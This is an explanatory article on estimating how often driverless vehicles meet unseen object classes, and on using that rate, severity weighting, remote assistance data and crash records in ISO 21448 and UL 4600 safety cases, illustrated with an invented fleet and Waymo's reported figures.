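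A simple sign that the bias has faded may be that the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this but does not yet have results. Even if the sign works for software, it will not work for all driving data, because when class frequencies follow a power law, classes met once outnumber classes met twice by at least two to one on average, however long the fleet drives.

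A fleet operator should therefore avoid adaptive bias rather than try to correct it. Staff can label every drive with its purpose and calculate the estimate only from drives planned without regard to earlier finds. Object classes seen on a targeted drive can still count as known. For example, if the routine log contains one emu and a vehicle at a farm show records another, the emu in the routine log is no longer a singleton, provided that nobody sent the vehicle there because of the first emu.

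Böhme also suggests comparing predictions with later discoveries throughout a test and using the difference to correct the next prediction. If the invented fleet keeps meeting twice as many novel objects on its routine drives as predicted, its staff could double the next estimate.

### When new classes appear in the world

Even a perfect record of today's roads will go out of date. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) gives electric scooters as an example of a class that developers may need to add as data accumulate, and notes that new classes often arrive with a change of region or sensors. This makes it hard to tell which of these changes caused a difference in the data.

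A simple model shows what more driving can achieve. Suppose $v$ new classes appear each year, and a vehicle meets each of them with probability $q$ per mile. The fleet drives $m$ miles a year, and after it first meets a class, its developer needs $L$ years to update the vehicles. Each new class then causes one first encounter, followed by about $qmL$ more during the delay. Multiplying by $v$ and dividing by the year's mileage gives the rate of encounters that the software has not been updated for:

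$$\frac{v}{m}+vqL$$

Only the first term depends on mileage. With invented values of $v$ = 2, $q$ = 0.00001, $m$ = 100 million and $L$ = 0.25, the first term is one encounter every 50 million miles and the second is one every 200,000. Over a year, the fleet would have two first encounters and about 500 more while waiting for updates. It would typically discover each new class within a day, so driving more would typically bring discovery forward by less than a day.

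The table shows the average distance between such encounters for other fleet sizes and for a delay of one week.

| Fleet miles per year | Three-month delay | One-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 miles | 49,000 miles |
| 1 million | 140,000 miles | 420,000 miles |
| 100 million | 200,000 miles | 2.5 million miles |
| 10 billion | 200,000 miles | 2.6 million miles |

How soon a small fleet can handle a new object class depends mainly on how long the fleet takes to find it. In a large fleet, most of the delay comes from the developer's response, which includes noticing the object, labeling examples, retraining and testing the software, and installing it in every vehicle. Staff can shorten this response by watching for new products and preparing before the first encounter.

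The model is pessimistic about products that spread slowly, because it assumes each class is at full frequency from the first day. Suppose a class starts at zero and takes a year to reach one encounter per 100,000 miles. With a three-month delay, the fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have one such encounter about every 1.2 million miles. Halving the delay would raise that interval to about 3.6 million miles, since the fleet would react while the class was still rare. Unlimited mileage would raise it only to 1.6 million.

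Suppose newly invented object classes cause one encounter every 200,000 miles. After 100,000 miles of driving, the hypothetical fleet meets an older class missing from its log every 3,300 miles, so new classes hardly matter. After 10 million miles, with a tail index of zero, it would meet an older missing class only once every 330,000 miles. New classes would then be the larger source of novelty, and a faster update process would help more than a longer log.

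## From meeting a novel object to causing harm

Most encounters with an unfamiliar object end without harm. A vehicle passes an emu on the verge or drives over a foam cushion, and nobody gets hurt. To turn the novelty rate into a risk, the fleet operator has to multiply it by the chance that a novel encounter causes harm:

$$\text{deaths per mile}=\text{novel encounters per mile}\times\text{chance of death per novel encounter}$$

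Suppose the invented fleet's operator will accept one death per billion miles from meeting novel objects. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a rate for human drivers of roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles from all causes, so the operator's limit is about a tenth of that. With one novel object every 3,300 miles, a billion miles include about 300,000 novel encounters. The chance of death in each must stay below about 3 in a million, or about 2 in a million if the encounter rate is at the upper end of Esty's interval.

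Checking this only by driving would take the fleet three billion miles, because the rule of three requires about 900,000 novel encounters without a death. Testing the death rate directly would take the same mileage, so the multiplication by itself doesn't reduce the driving needed.

Engineers can estimate the chance of death more easily if they split it into steps they can measure separately. If one in 300 collisions with novel objects is fatal (an invented figure), the vehicle can collide in at most one novel encounter in 1,000 to keep deaths to one per 300,000 encounters. About 3,000 independent test encounters without a collision would support that collision rate at 95% confidence. Engineers can stage these encounters on a track or in simulation, but only with objects they have thought of.

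### Why an average can mislead

A vehicle can drive over an empty cardboard box, but a steel beam hanging off the back of a lorry could come through the windscreen. If a vehicle meets the unseen class $s$ on average $p_s$ times per mile, and each encounter has a chance $h_s$ of causing a death, the risk from all unseen classes is

$$R=\sum_{s\text{ unseen}}p_s h_s$$

Dividing $R$ by the novelty rate gives the average chance of death per novel encounter. In the invented example below, nearly all of the risk comes from one class.

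| Missing classes | Encounters per million miles | Chance of death per encounter | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many nearly harmless classes | 299 | 1 in 10 million | 0.03 |
| One dangerous class | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The average risk is 3.4 in a million, which just misses the target, but no encounter on this road has a risk close to that average. If engineers test the vehicle on 100 novel objects, chosen in proportion to how often they occur on the road, there is a 72% chance that none of them belongs to the dangerous class, in which case the vehicle would look far safer than it is.

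More driving can also lower the novelty rate without lowering the risk much. Suppose the fleet extends its log to a million miles, and encounters with the harmless missing classes become ten times rarer. There is still a 41% chance that the additional miles include no encounter with the dangerous class. In that case, the vehicles would meet a novel object once every 32,000 miles instead of every 3,300, but the risk would fall by 3%, so the average chance of death per novel encounter would be almost ten times higher.

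Multiplying the averages of separate steps can go wrong in the same way. If the objects a vehicle is most likely to hit are also the deadliest to hit, multiplying the average chance of a collision by the average chance that a collision kills will underestimate the chance of a death.

The rule for defining classes also affects the average chance of death per novel encounter. Grouping classes by how the vehicle should respond cut the invented fleet's novelty rate to one object every 14,000 miles, which appears to raise the allowed chance of death per encounter to 14 in a million. The encounters that no longer count as novel were probably the less dangerous ones, so the actual average for the rest will be higher too.

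### Weighting the missing mass by severity

The sum $R$ is a missing mass weighted by severity, expressed per mile. If every $h_s$ is 1, it is simply the novelty rate. Staff can estimate it from singletons by the same leave-one-out argument as before, adding up the severities of the classes met once instead of counting the classes. After $t$ miles, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s\text{ met once}}h_s$$

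Its standard error, by the reasoning behind Esty's interval, is about

$$\frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\sum_{s\text{ met once}}h_s^2+2\sum_{s\text{ met twice}}h_s^2}$$

This works reasonably well when many missing classes have similar severities, but it fails on the road in the table. A 100,000-mile log has about a 90% chance of missing the dangerous class. If it does, and the 30 classes met once and the 14 met twice are all nearly harmless, the estimate is 0.03 deaths per billion miles, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.045. The true figure is 1.03, more than 20 times the upper end of that interval.

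In another 9% of logs, the dangerous class appears exactly once. The estimate then jumps to about ten deaths per billion miles, even though that class is no longer missing and the remaining risk is only 0.03. The standard error doesn't guard against such errors, because it depends on the severities of classes in the log.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman uses a lottery to explain the same difficulty. The Powerball grand prize has odds of about 1 in 292 million, so the results of a million tickets will almost certainly not include the most important outcome. Koopman compares a severe crash to winning such a lottery in reverse, and argues that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake.

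An operator could instead assume an upper limit on severity. If no unseen class has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death per encounter, the invented fleet's risk is at most 300 deaths per billion miles. This limit is conservative, but it is too high to be useful because it treats every novel object as if it were as dangerous as the steel beam.

Listing dangerous classes in advance gives a tighter limit. If each encounter with a class has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death, three million miles without meeting that class would show with 95% confidence that the class causes no more than one death per billion miles. The combined limit for several such classes is the sum of their individual limits.

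Near misses also provide information about severity. Liu and Feng consider software that learns to drive from data in which only one example in a million is informative. Under a simplifying assumption, they prove that updates based on all the data have at least a million times the variance of updates based on the informative examples alone. They recommend concentrating on the informative events, including both crashes and near misses. A fleet's staff could record how close a vehicle came to each rare object and how hard it had to brake. Every singleton would then give them some evidence about severity, whereas deaths are far too rare to rely on.

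### Fewer novel objects, or safe behaviour without recognition

The operator can meet the target by reducing the novelty rate or by making each novel encounter safer. Suppose engineers can show only that the chance of death per novel encounter is below 1 in 10,000. The novelty rate must then fall to one object every 100,000 miles, about a thirtieth of the invented fleet's present rate. The total mileage this would take depends on the tail index:

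| Tail index | Total miles recorded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million |
| 0.125 | 4.9 million |
| 0.5 | 92 million |
| 0.8 | 2.6 trillion |

A large fleet can manage the first three, although the chance of death per encounter may rise as the harmless classes drop out.

Making the vehicle stop for any solid obstacle, whether or not it recognises the object, also covers classes nobody thought of. But the vehicle must detect the obstacle early enough to stop, and unknown-object detectors still miss many objects in single images.

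The vehicle must also avoid stopping hard for steam or a drifting bag, because the driver behind may not react in time. Suppose it makes one needless hard stop every 1,000 miles, and each stop has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a death. These stops would use up a tenth of the budget of one death per billion miles, and one stop every 100 miles would use up all of it.

Stopping does not make every novel encounter safe. It gives little protection from a loose wheel rolling towards the vehicle, and a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard. Some dangers, such as a flooded road, involve no solid obstacle to stop for.

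Ed Olson, chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility, hopes that vehicles will learn to reason about situations they have never seen. Olson told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case "doesn't work very well" because new situations keep appearing. Olson thinks general vision software handles odd objects fairly well, such as a disco ball carried down the street, but has more trouble with unusual human behaviour. If so, counting unseen object classes addresses the easier part of the problem.

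### What deployed fleets have reported

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the most detailed figures. It reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix and 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Single-vehicle crashes are the most relevant to novel objects, since a vehicle that hits a sofa usually hits nothing else. Waymo reports two such crashes with an injury, compared with 72 expected from human drivers over the same distance. It reports no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 54 expected. If Waymo's vehicles met novel objects as often as the invented fleet, they would have had about 82,000 novel encounters over that distance. Even if both injury crashes involved a novel object, only about one novel encounter in 41,000 would have led to an injury in a single-vehicle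 crash.

This is encouraging, but it does not reach the target. Even if novel objects had caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 11 deaths per billion miles. The single-vehicle figures also exclude crashes in which a vehicle swerves around a mattress and hits another car, and the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

Waymo reports 88 front-to-rear collisions with an injury, compared with 169 expected, which is the smallest improvement among the injury crash types. These collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The 88 include ordinary collisions in traffic, whichever vehicle was in front, so one cannot tell from this count how many followed a sudden stop for an object.

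Waymo's software recalls mostly concern things its vehicles had met before. In May 2025, the company recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), covers software released before 7 November 2024. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none causing injury. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* dates the earliest to December 2022.

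After the first few collisions, gates and chains must have been in Waymo's recordings. A Good–Turing estimate would have counted them as known classes, yet vehicles kept hitting them. The missing mass therefore covers only part of the risk from objects. The operator also has to add up, across known classes, how often vehicles meet an object and cause harm by mishandling it.

Closed lanes are a more recent example. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis whose software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Vehicles had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November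 and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action, and a vehicle that tried to pass highway patrol cars while officers were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

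Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reports that Waymo was keeping its vehicles off freeways while it worked on a lasting fix. The other concerned vehicles that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault that a software update had already corrected.

Cones, police officers and patrol cars are familiar classes, but the vehicles apparently failed to work out what they meant together. A rule to stop for solid obstacles would not have helped wherever the closed lane was physically open. The recurrence after June also weakens the assumption that a class stops being a problem once a fleet has recorded it, which every forecast of falling novelty relies on.

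### Why incident reports cannot supply singleton counts

Public crash reports are a poor substitute for a fleet's own log because they cover only encounters that went wrong, which distorts the counts much as upload triggers do. If a fleet has passed 10,000 gates and hit one, the reports will include only that one gate, and an emu the fleet passed safely will not appear in them.

Crash reports include minor collisions but leave out nearly all encounters, because vehicles pass most objects without touching them. According to Waymo, operators must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and about 41% of its reported collisions changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

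The mileage needed to calculate a rate may also be missing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Engineers can still use crash reports to identify known classes that a fleet mishandles. Sixteen collisions with gates and chains are good evidence of a problem, but to calculate the chance of a collision per encounter, engineers would also need to know how many barriers the vehicles passed safely.

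### Remote assistance

When a robotaxi cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from a person in an operations centre. Koopman argued in 2026 that robotaxis now depend heavily on this help in rare situations. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign in a construction worker's hand calls for different behaviour from one on a fixed post, although any fleet has recorded signs, poles and people.

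Koopman considers the supply of such cases infinite for practical purposes, and adds that retraining on a known case sometimes fails to fix it. Safety does not require catching them all, only enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he says, four things must go right:

1. The vehicle must recognise that it needs help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
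2. The assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to resolve the problem.
4. The assistant must rarely make mistakes, since the vehicle may have no way to catch them.

The companies reply that their remote assistants advise vehicles but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that assistants answer specific requests from the vehicle and do not monitor it continuously, and that the driving system can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes one exception, a US-based response team that could move a stopped vehicle.

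Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives a similar account for the driverless-truck company Aurora. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, in a reply published alongside Interiano's, says that assistants can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal behaviour, but the software must check each one before acting.

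These replies resolve the worry that a lost connection or a slow response could cause a crash, provided that the vehicle can always find somewhere safe to stop. They don't fully address Koopman's first and fourth points. A vehicle that mistakes a novel object for a familiar one will not ask for help, and one that asks because it cannot interpret a scene can't reliably judge whether the answer is right. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that in one case under federal investigation, a Waymo vehicle relied on wrong information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

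Remote help is also too slow for an object already close ahead. Waymo gives a typical one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, but Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers about 130 metres in ten seconds, so it has to slow down or stop safely by itself before an assistant can help.

The number of assistants may be less of a constraint. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week. At the invented fleet's novelty rate, vehicles driving that many miles would meet about seven novel objects an hour. Assistants also handle many other requests, and Koopman warns that a power cut could cause many vehicles to request help at the same time.

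The vehicle's ability to recognise that it needs help has a larger effect on the risk. If it asks for help in a share $a$ of novel encounters, the average chance of death is

$$h=(1-a)\,h_{\text{no request}}+a\,h_{\text{request}}$$

Suppose the chance of death in a novel encounter is 1 in 1,000 when the vehicle does not ask and zero when it does. If the vehicle asks 99% of the time, the average chance of death per novel encounter is 10 in a million, three times the limit. To meet the limit, it would have to ask in at least 99.67% of novel encounters.

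Outsiders cannot tell how close any fleet comes to this. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often assistants help. May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing and that comparisons between companies could mislead.

An operator could measure $a$ on its own vehicles. By the rule of three, it would need about 900 independent novel encounters in which the vehicle requested help every time, which would take three million miles at the invented fleet's rate. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than a week. Finding the encounters in which a vehicle did not request help would be harder, because reviewers would have to search records of ordinary driving without a request to mark them.

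## Using the estimate in a safety argument

Before releasing a driverless vehicle, a developer usually writes a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The novelty rate and the chance of harm per novel encounter can both serve as evidence, mainly in the part about unforeseen situations, which the standard ISO 21448 treats as a separate task.

### What ISO 21448 asks about unknown scenarios

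ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not in its specification. An object class missing from the driving data can cause the same kind of problem.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Similarly, species richness is the number of object classes, while missing mass is the probability that the next object belongs to a class absent from the data.

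Clause 11 deals with the unknown scenarios, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises its requirements. Developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per mile. Recommended methods include exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. Developers must justify their choice of methods and, after release, monitor whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

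*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) quotes the standard on whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". A novelty estimate measures something close to this likelihood. The standard lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but according to the paper it has no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. An operator should therefore present a Good–Turing estimate as the operator's own method and justify it, without implying that the standard prescribes it.

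Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard's clauses on evaluating hazards, finding their triggers and planning tests all allow a purely qualitative assessment. They criticise this because the standard also promotes numerical acceptance criteria, which a developer can only check with a numerical estimate of risk. In July 2026, ISO started work on a draft of a second edition that will replace the 2022 text, so a safety case should state which edition it follows.

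### Where the novelty rate fits

An annex to the standard uses a formula similar to the earlier one for deaths per mile. The rate of hazardous behaviour is the number of triggers per mile times the chance of hazardous behaviour per trigger. Engineers can estimate the two factors by different methods. Betschinske and colleagues explain that if the upper limit for each factor has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the product of the limits has at most a 5% chance of being too low.

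An encounter with a novel object can be treated as the trigger for hazardous behaviour. For the invented fleet, the upper end of Esty's interval is one novel object every 2,200 miles, and there is about a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher. Suppose engineers also stage 1,000 independent encounters with objects the detector has never seen, and the vehicle does nothing hazardous in any of them. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of hazardous behaviour per encounter is then below 3.7 in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of one hazardous behaviour towards a novel object every 600,000 miles. Showing this by driving alone would take 1.8 million miles with no such behaviour.

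The saving is real only if the staged objects are at least as difficult for the vehicle as the unseen ones, and nobody can confirm this in advance. Objects from a held-out drive are the closest substitute for unseen objects, if engineers test the vehicle on them before using them for training.

Putze and colleagues propose an upper limit on the probability of harm that adds up the contributions of all known triggers. It assumes that harm comes only from triggers the engineers have identified, so it leaves out unseen object classes. An operator could include them with one more term:

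$$P(\text{harm})\le\sum_{\text{known }T}P(T)\,P(\text{harm}\mid T)+P(\text{novel})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{novel})$$

The Good–Turing estimate supplies $P(\text{novel})$. It does not cover unexpected behavior by familiar road users, which would need a separate term.

Putze and colleagues also warn that how often a vehicle meets a trigger depends on its own decisions, such as its choice of route. If human test drivers preferred quiet streets and the automated vehicle takes motorways, the fleet's log was recorded on the wrong roads for estimating how often the automated vehicle will meet the trigger.

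### Arguing from rarity under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition (UL, 2023) requires developers to consider changes in object types over a vehicle's life. It leaves others to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

One of its examples has the same structure as an argument about novel objects. A developer excludes snow from the operational design domain, but snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip. In the safety case, the developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow and, with evidence, that snow is so infrequent in that location that the extra risk from these stops is acceptable. For novel objects, the novelty rate would be the evidence of rarity, and tests would have to show that the vehicle's response is tolerable.

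Stopping is not always tolerable, even when nothing hits the vehicle. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe numerous reports of robotaxis in San Francisco getting in the way of emergency responders, often because a vehicle had immobilised itself to avoid a crash. Crash statistics do not include delays like a fire engine arriving late because of a stopped robotaxi.

UL 4600 also defines safety performance indicators, which are operational measures tied to a vehicle's safety case. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) stresses that these indicators should include early warnings such as near misses as well as crashes. The novelty rate would make a good early-warning indicator. If vehicles meet novel objects more often than the safety case allows for, the operator can find out before anyone is hurt.

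### The surprise arrival rate

Koopman recommends a related measure in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). Software testers have long tracked how many new bugs they find each week and released the software once the number was low enough. Koopman applies this idea to "surprises", which are gaps in a vehicle's requirements or things in its environment that the developer did not know about. Ordinary software bugs don't count, because the developer knew what the vehicle should do but built it wrongly.

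Surprises are different from disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up. Suppose a test fleet has 50 disengagements in a month. Engineers investigate each one and find that software bugs caused 30, overcautious drivers 15 and gaps in the requirements 5. Only the five caused by those gaps are surprises. Engineers also have to look for surprises in near misses and harmless odd behaviour, which may not lead to a disengagement.

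The measure also differs from the novelty rate. A cyclist riding backwards may be a surprise even though the fleet has recorded thousands of cyclists. An emu by the road belongs to a new class, but it may not be a surprise if the requirements already cover all large animals.

If surprises occur about once an hour during testing, they will probably occur at about the same rate after release. If none has occurred in 100,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one every 33,000 hours. A rising rate may mean that the software has become worse at dealing with the unknown, or that the world has changed. Koopman doesn't expect the rate to reach zero, but before release he wants it to be acceptably low and wants evidence that the vehicle usually recognises a surprise and responds safely.

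The average discovery rate over a whole test campaign can overstate the current rate. The invented fleet found 240 classes in 100,000 miles, or one every 420 miles, but by the end it was meeting a new class only once every 3,300 miles. The last 10,000 miles alone would better reflect the current rate, but they contain only about three discoveries, too few for a precise estimate. The Good–Turing estimate gets the current rate from the classes seen exactly once in the whole log. Engineers could apply the same method to surprises if they kept recording repeats of each type after fixing it.

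Extrapolating the trend is riskier. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, caution that the models software engineers use for this can't be trusted in advance. Even a model that usually works for a given system can occasionally be seriously wrong.

### What a crash record can show

The most direct evidence of safety is a long record of driving with few serious crashes. An annex to ISO 21448 calculates how far a vehicle must drive without an event in the same way as the rule of three. For 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen at most once per 100 million miles, a vehicle must drive about 300 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation in 2016, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that testing by mileage alone takes an enormous amount of driving. Waymo had driven 271.3 million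 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, which is close to the 300 million.

If the test allows one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 470 million miles, and if it allows two, to about 630 million. The developer has to choose the number of allowed crashes in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a test after a failure increases the chance of passing an unsafe vehicle.

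A vehicle that meets the limit can also fail the test, so a failure doesn't prove that a vehicle is worse than the limit. A vehicle that averages one fatal crash every 200 million miles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without one.

A crash record already accounts for novel objects at the rate the fleet meets them. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a fatal crash, the resulting upper limit of ten fatal crashes per billion miles covers sofas, emus and everything else on those roads. If the operator separately estimates that novel objects cause up to three fatal crashes per billion miles, adding this to the ten would count the same risk twice.

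The extra term belongs in a total based on tests of known scenarios, because those tests leave out novel objects. If the tests support a limit of six fatal crashes per billion miles from known scenarios, adding three for novel objects brings the total to nine. The operator can compare this total with the crash record. If the total were 100 per billion miles, the fleet should have had up to 30 fatal crashes in 300 million miles, and a record with none would show that the total was far too pessimistic.

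### What the novelty estimate adds

We can learn almost nothing from a small fleet's record of fatal crashes. After 100,000 miles without one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one fatal crash every 33,000 miles, which is far above any plausible rate. The same 100,000 miles are enough to estimate the hypothetical fleet's novelty rate with a margin of error of about 50%.

The estimate also helps with questions about the future. Leaving one city at a time out of the data gives at least some idea of how much the novelty rate varies between cities, whereas a crash record from Phoenix does not show how many unfamiliar objects a vehicle will meet in Oslo. The counts of rare classes support a forecast of how much another 100,000 miles of recording would lower the rate.

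Some severe events are too rare to have happened yet. Koopman and Wagner apply the heavy-tail argument to a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests. For example, if 1,000 kinds of dangerous event each happen once every 50 billion miles, there is an 82% chance that the road tests include none of them. The recorded data would contain about two on average. These singletons would indicate that more kinds are missing, but not how deadly the missing kinds are.

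### What a software update changes

Crash statistics usually assume that a vehicle's crash rate stays constant, and Zhao and colleagues name software updates as one reason it may not. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. That is enough to show, at best, that fatal crashes happen no more than once every 8 million miles. To count miles driven by earlier versions, the operator needs a separate argument that the new version is no worse than the old ones. Koopman and Wagner think that collecting the full road evidence again for each update would probably be unaffordable.

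The novelty rate survives an update better because it mainly describes the roads.

| Evidence | Effect of an update | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crash record | It describes the old software | Show that the new version is no worse, or collect new miles |
| Novelty rate | None, if the routes and the way staff record and label objects stay the same | Check whether the update changed the routes, upload triggers or labelling software |
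| Chance of hazardous behaviour per novel encounter | It may rise or fall | Repeat the tests with the new version |
| Surprise arrival rate | Fixes remove some surprises, and new functions may introduce others | Count again for every function that changed |

Some of the repeated tests can use old recordings. Betschinske and colleagues describe a study that estimated how often an emergency braking system reacts to false alarms by running its current software on data from earlier vehicles. Anyone using this method has to show that the old data still represent what the new system receives. If the new vehicles have different cameras, for example, an old video of a mattress may be easier or harder for the software than one from the new cameras.

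Koopman and Wagner accept that a developer will probably have to release a vehicle before the evidence is conclusive. They propose releasing it when a practicable amount of testing supports expecting it to be acceptably safe, and then using data from the road to reduce the uncertainty. They also require rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, and they reject the argument that initial standards can be lower because updates will fix the problems. Their approach exposes other road users to the uncertainty until those data reduce it, so it depends on the operator responding quickly to near misses. Publishing a novelty rate with a threshold for action would let outsiders check part of the operator's commitment to do so.

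### Scenario tests and the question of completeness

Most developers prefer to test vehicles on selected scenarios because it takes far less driving. According to Zhao and colleagues, this kind of testing can't yet answer several basic questions, including when to stop and how much risk remains afterwards. Their remedy is to estimate the probability that a vehicle fails in a randomly chosen scenario. If a catalogue divides driving into types, with type $i$ making up a share $w_i$ of real driving and having a failure probability $\theta_i$, the overall probability is

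$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

This works if the shares add up to one. If scenarios missing from the catalogue make up 2% of driving, a vehicle that handles every catalogued scenario perfectly could still have a failure probability of up to 2%. A Good–Turing estimate for scenarios would give that missing share.

Zhao and colleagues also show that neither kind of testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose a catalogue has 100 types and engineers test all of them equally. A type that makes up 1 in 10,000 real scenarios gets 100 times as many tests as in ordinary driving, so engineers find the faults it exposes sooner. A type that makes up 10% of driving gets a tenth as many tests as on the road. An object missing from the catalogue gets no tests, whereas a vehicle on the road will meet it eventually.

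Finding more faults does not necessarily make a vehicle much safer. A study of large IBM systems, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults may matter less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

Simulators are also hard to validate for rare failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest accepting a simulator if its failure rate is close enough to the rate in a sample of real scenarios. They acknowledge that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that misses those failures could pass. Failures involving novel objects are likely to be among those missed, because someone has to think of an object before modelling it.

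A developer can try to argue that its catalogue is complete. Birkemeyer and colleagues consider completeness necessary for calculating residual risk, but they regard modelling the whole real world as infeasible. They reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. They judged coverage on five levels: the road itself, its equipment, temporary changes, moving road users and weather.

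A catalogue can cover all five levels and still omit most of the objects a vehicle might meet. For example, the animal in its "animal crosses the road" scenario may always be a deer. A completeness argument therefore needs both a well-organised list and a check against open-ended recordings. A related standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), has one annex on using constrained random tests to find unknown critical scenarios and another on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting test parameter ranges.

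### Kodiak's risk assessment

*Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, by Smith, is the driverless-truck company Kodiak's own account of how it combines known and unknown risks. Kodiak uses probabilistic risk assessment, a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers developed. For each scenario, the company estimates how often a truck meets it, how likely a collision then is and how severe the collision would be. A lack of evidence about a scenario counts against the truck. Kodiak updates the estimates as data arrive and compares the result with human drivers.

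Kodiak looks for unknown failures with a simulation tool called BreakPoint, which adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving software and searches for those that lead to a collision. Smith reports that BreakPoint found a case in which the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles in the industrial areas where some trucks work. Kodiak estimates that this case would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of driving.

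The approach could reveal what happens when the software misjudges a novel object, without requiring a guess at what the object is. But because BreakPoint searches for failures, the number it finds does not show how often they happen on the road. Kodiak still needs road data to estimate that frequency, and a novelty rate could supply the first factor for objects it has not listed. Smith gives no collision rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well the assessment works. The published example is also not especially rare, since a fleet could meet a problem of that frequency many times in a million miles.

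### A model claim

The invented fleet's operator could put the following claim in its safety case:

> Within the stated operational design domain, a vehicle will meet objects of a class absent from the log on average no more than once every 2,200 miles. This rate is the upper end of a 95% interval. Staff set the rule for defining classes before counting, and a group of similar objects counts as one encounter. The claim applies to the same mix of routes and seasons as the log, for 12 months after release. It lapses if vehicles have 18 or more such encounters in their first 22,000 miles.

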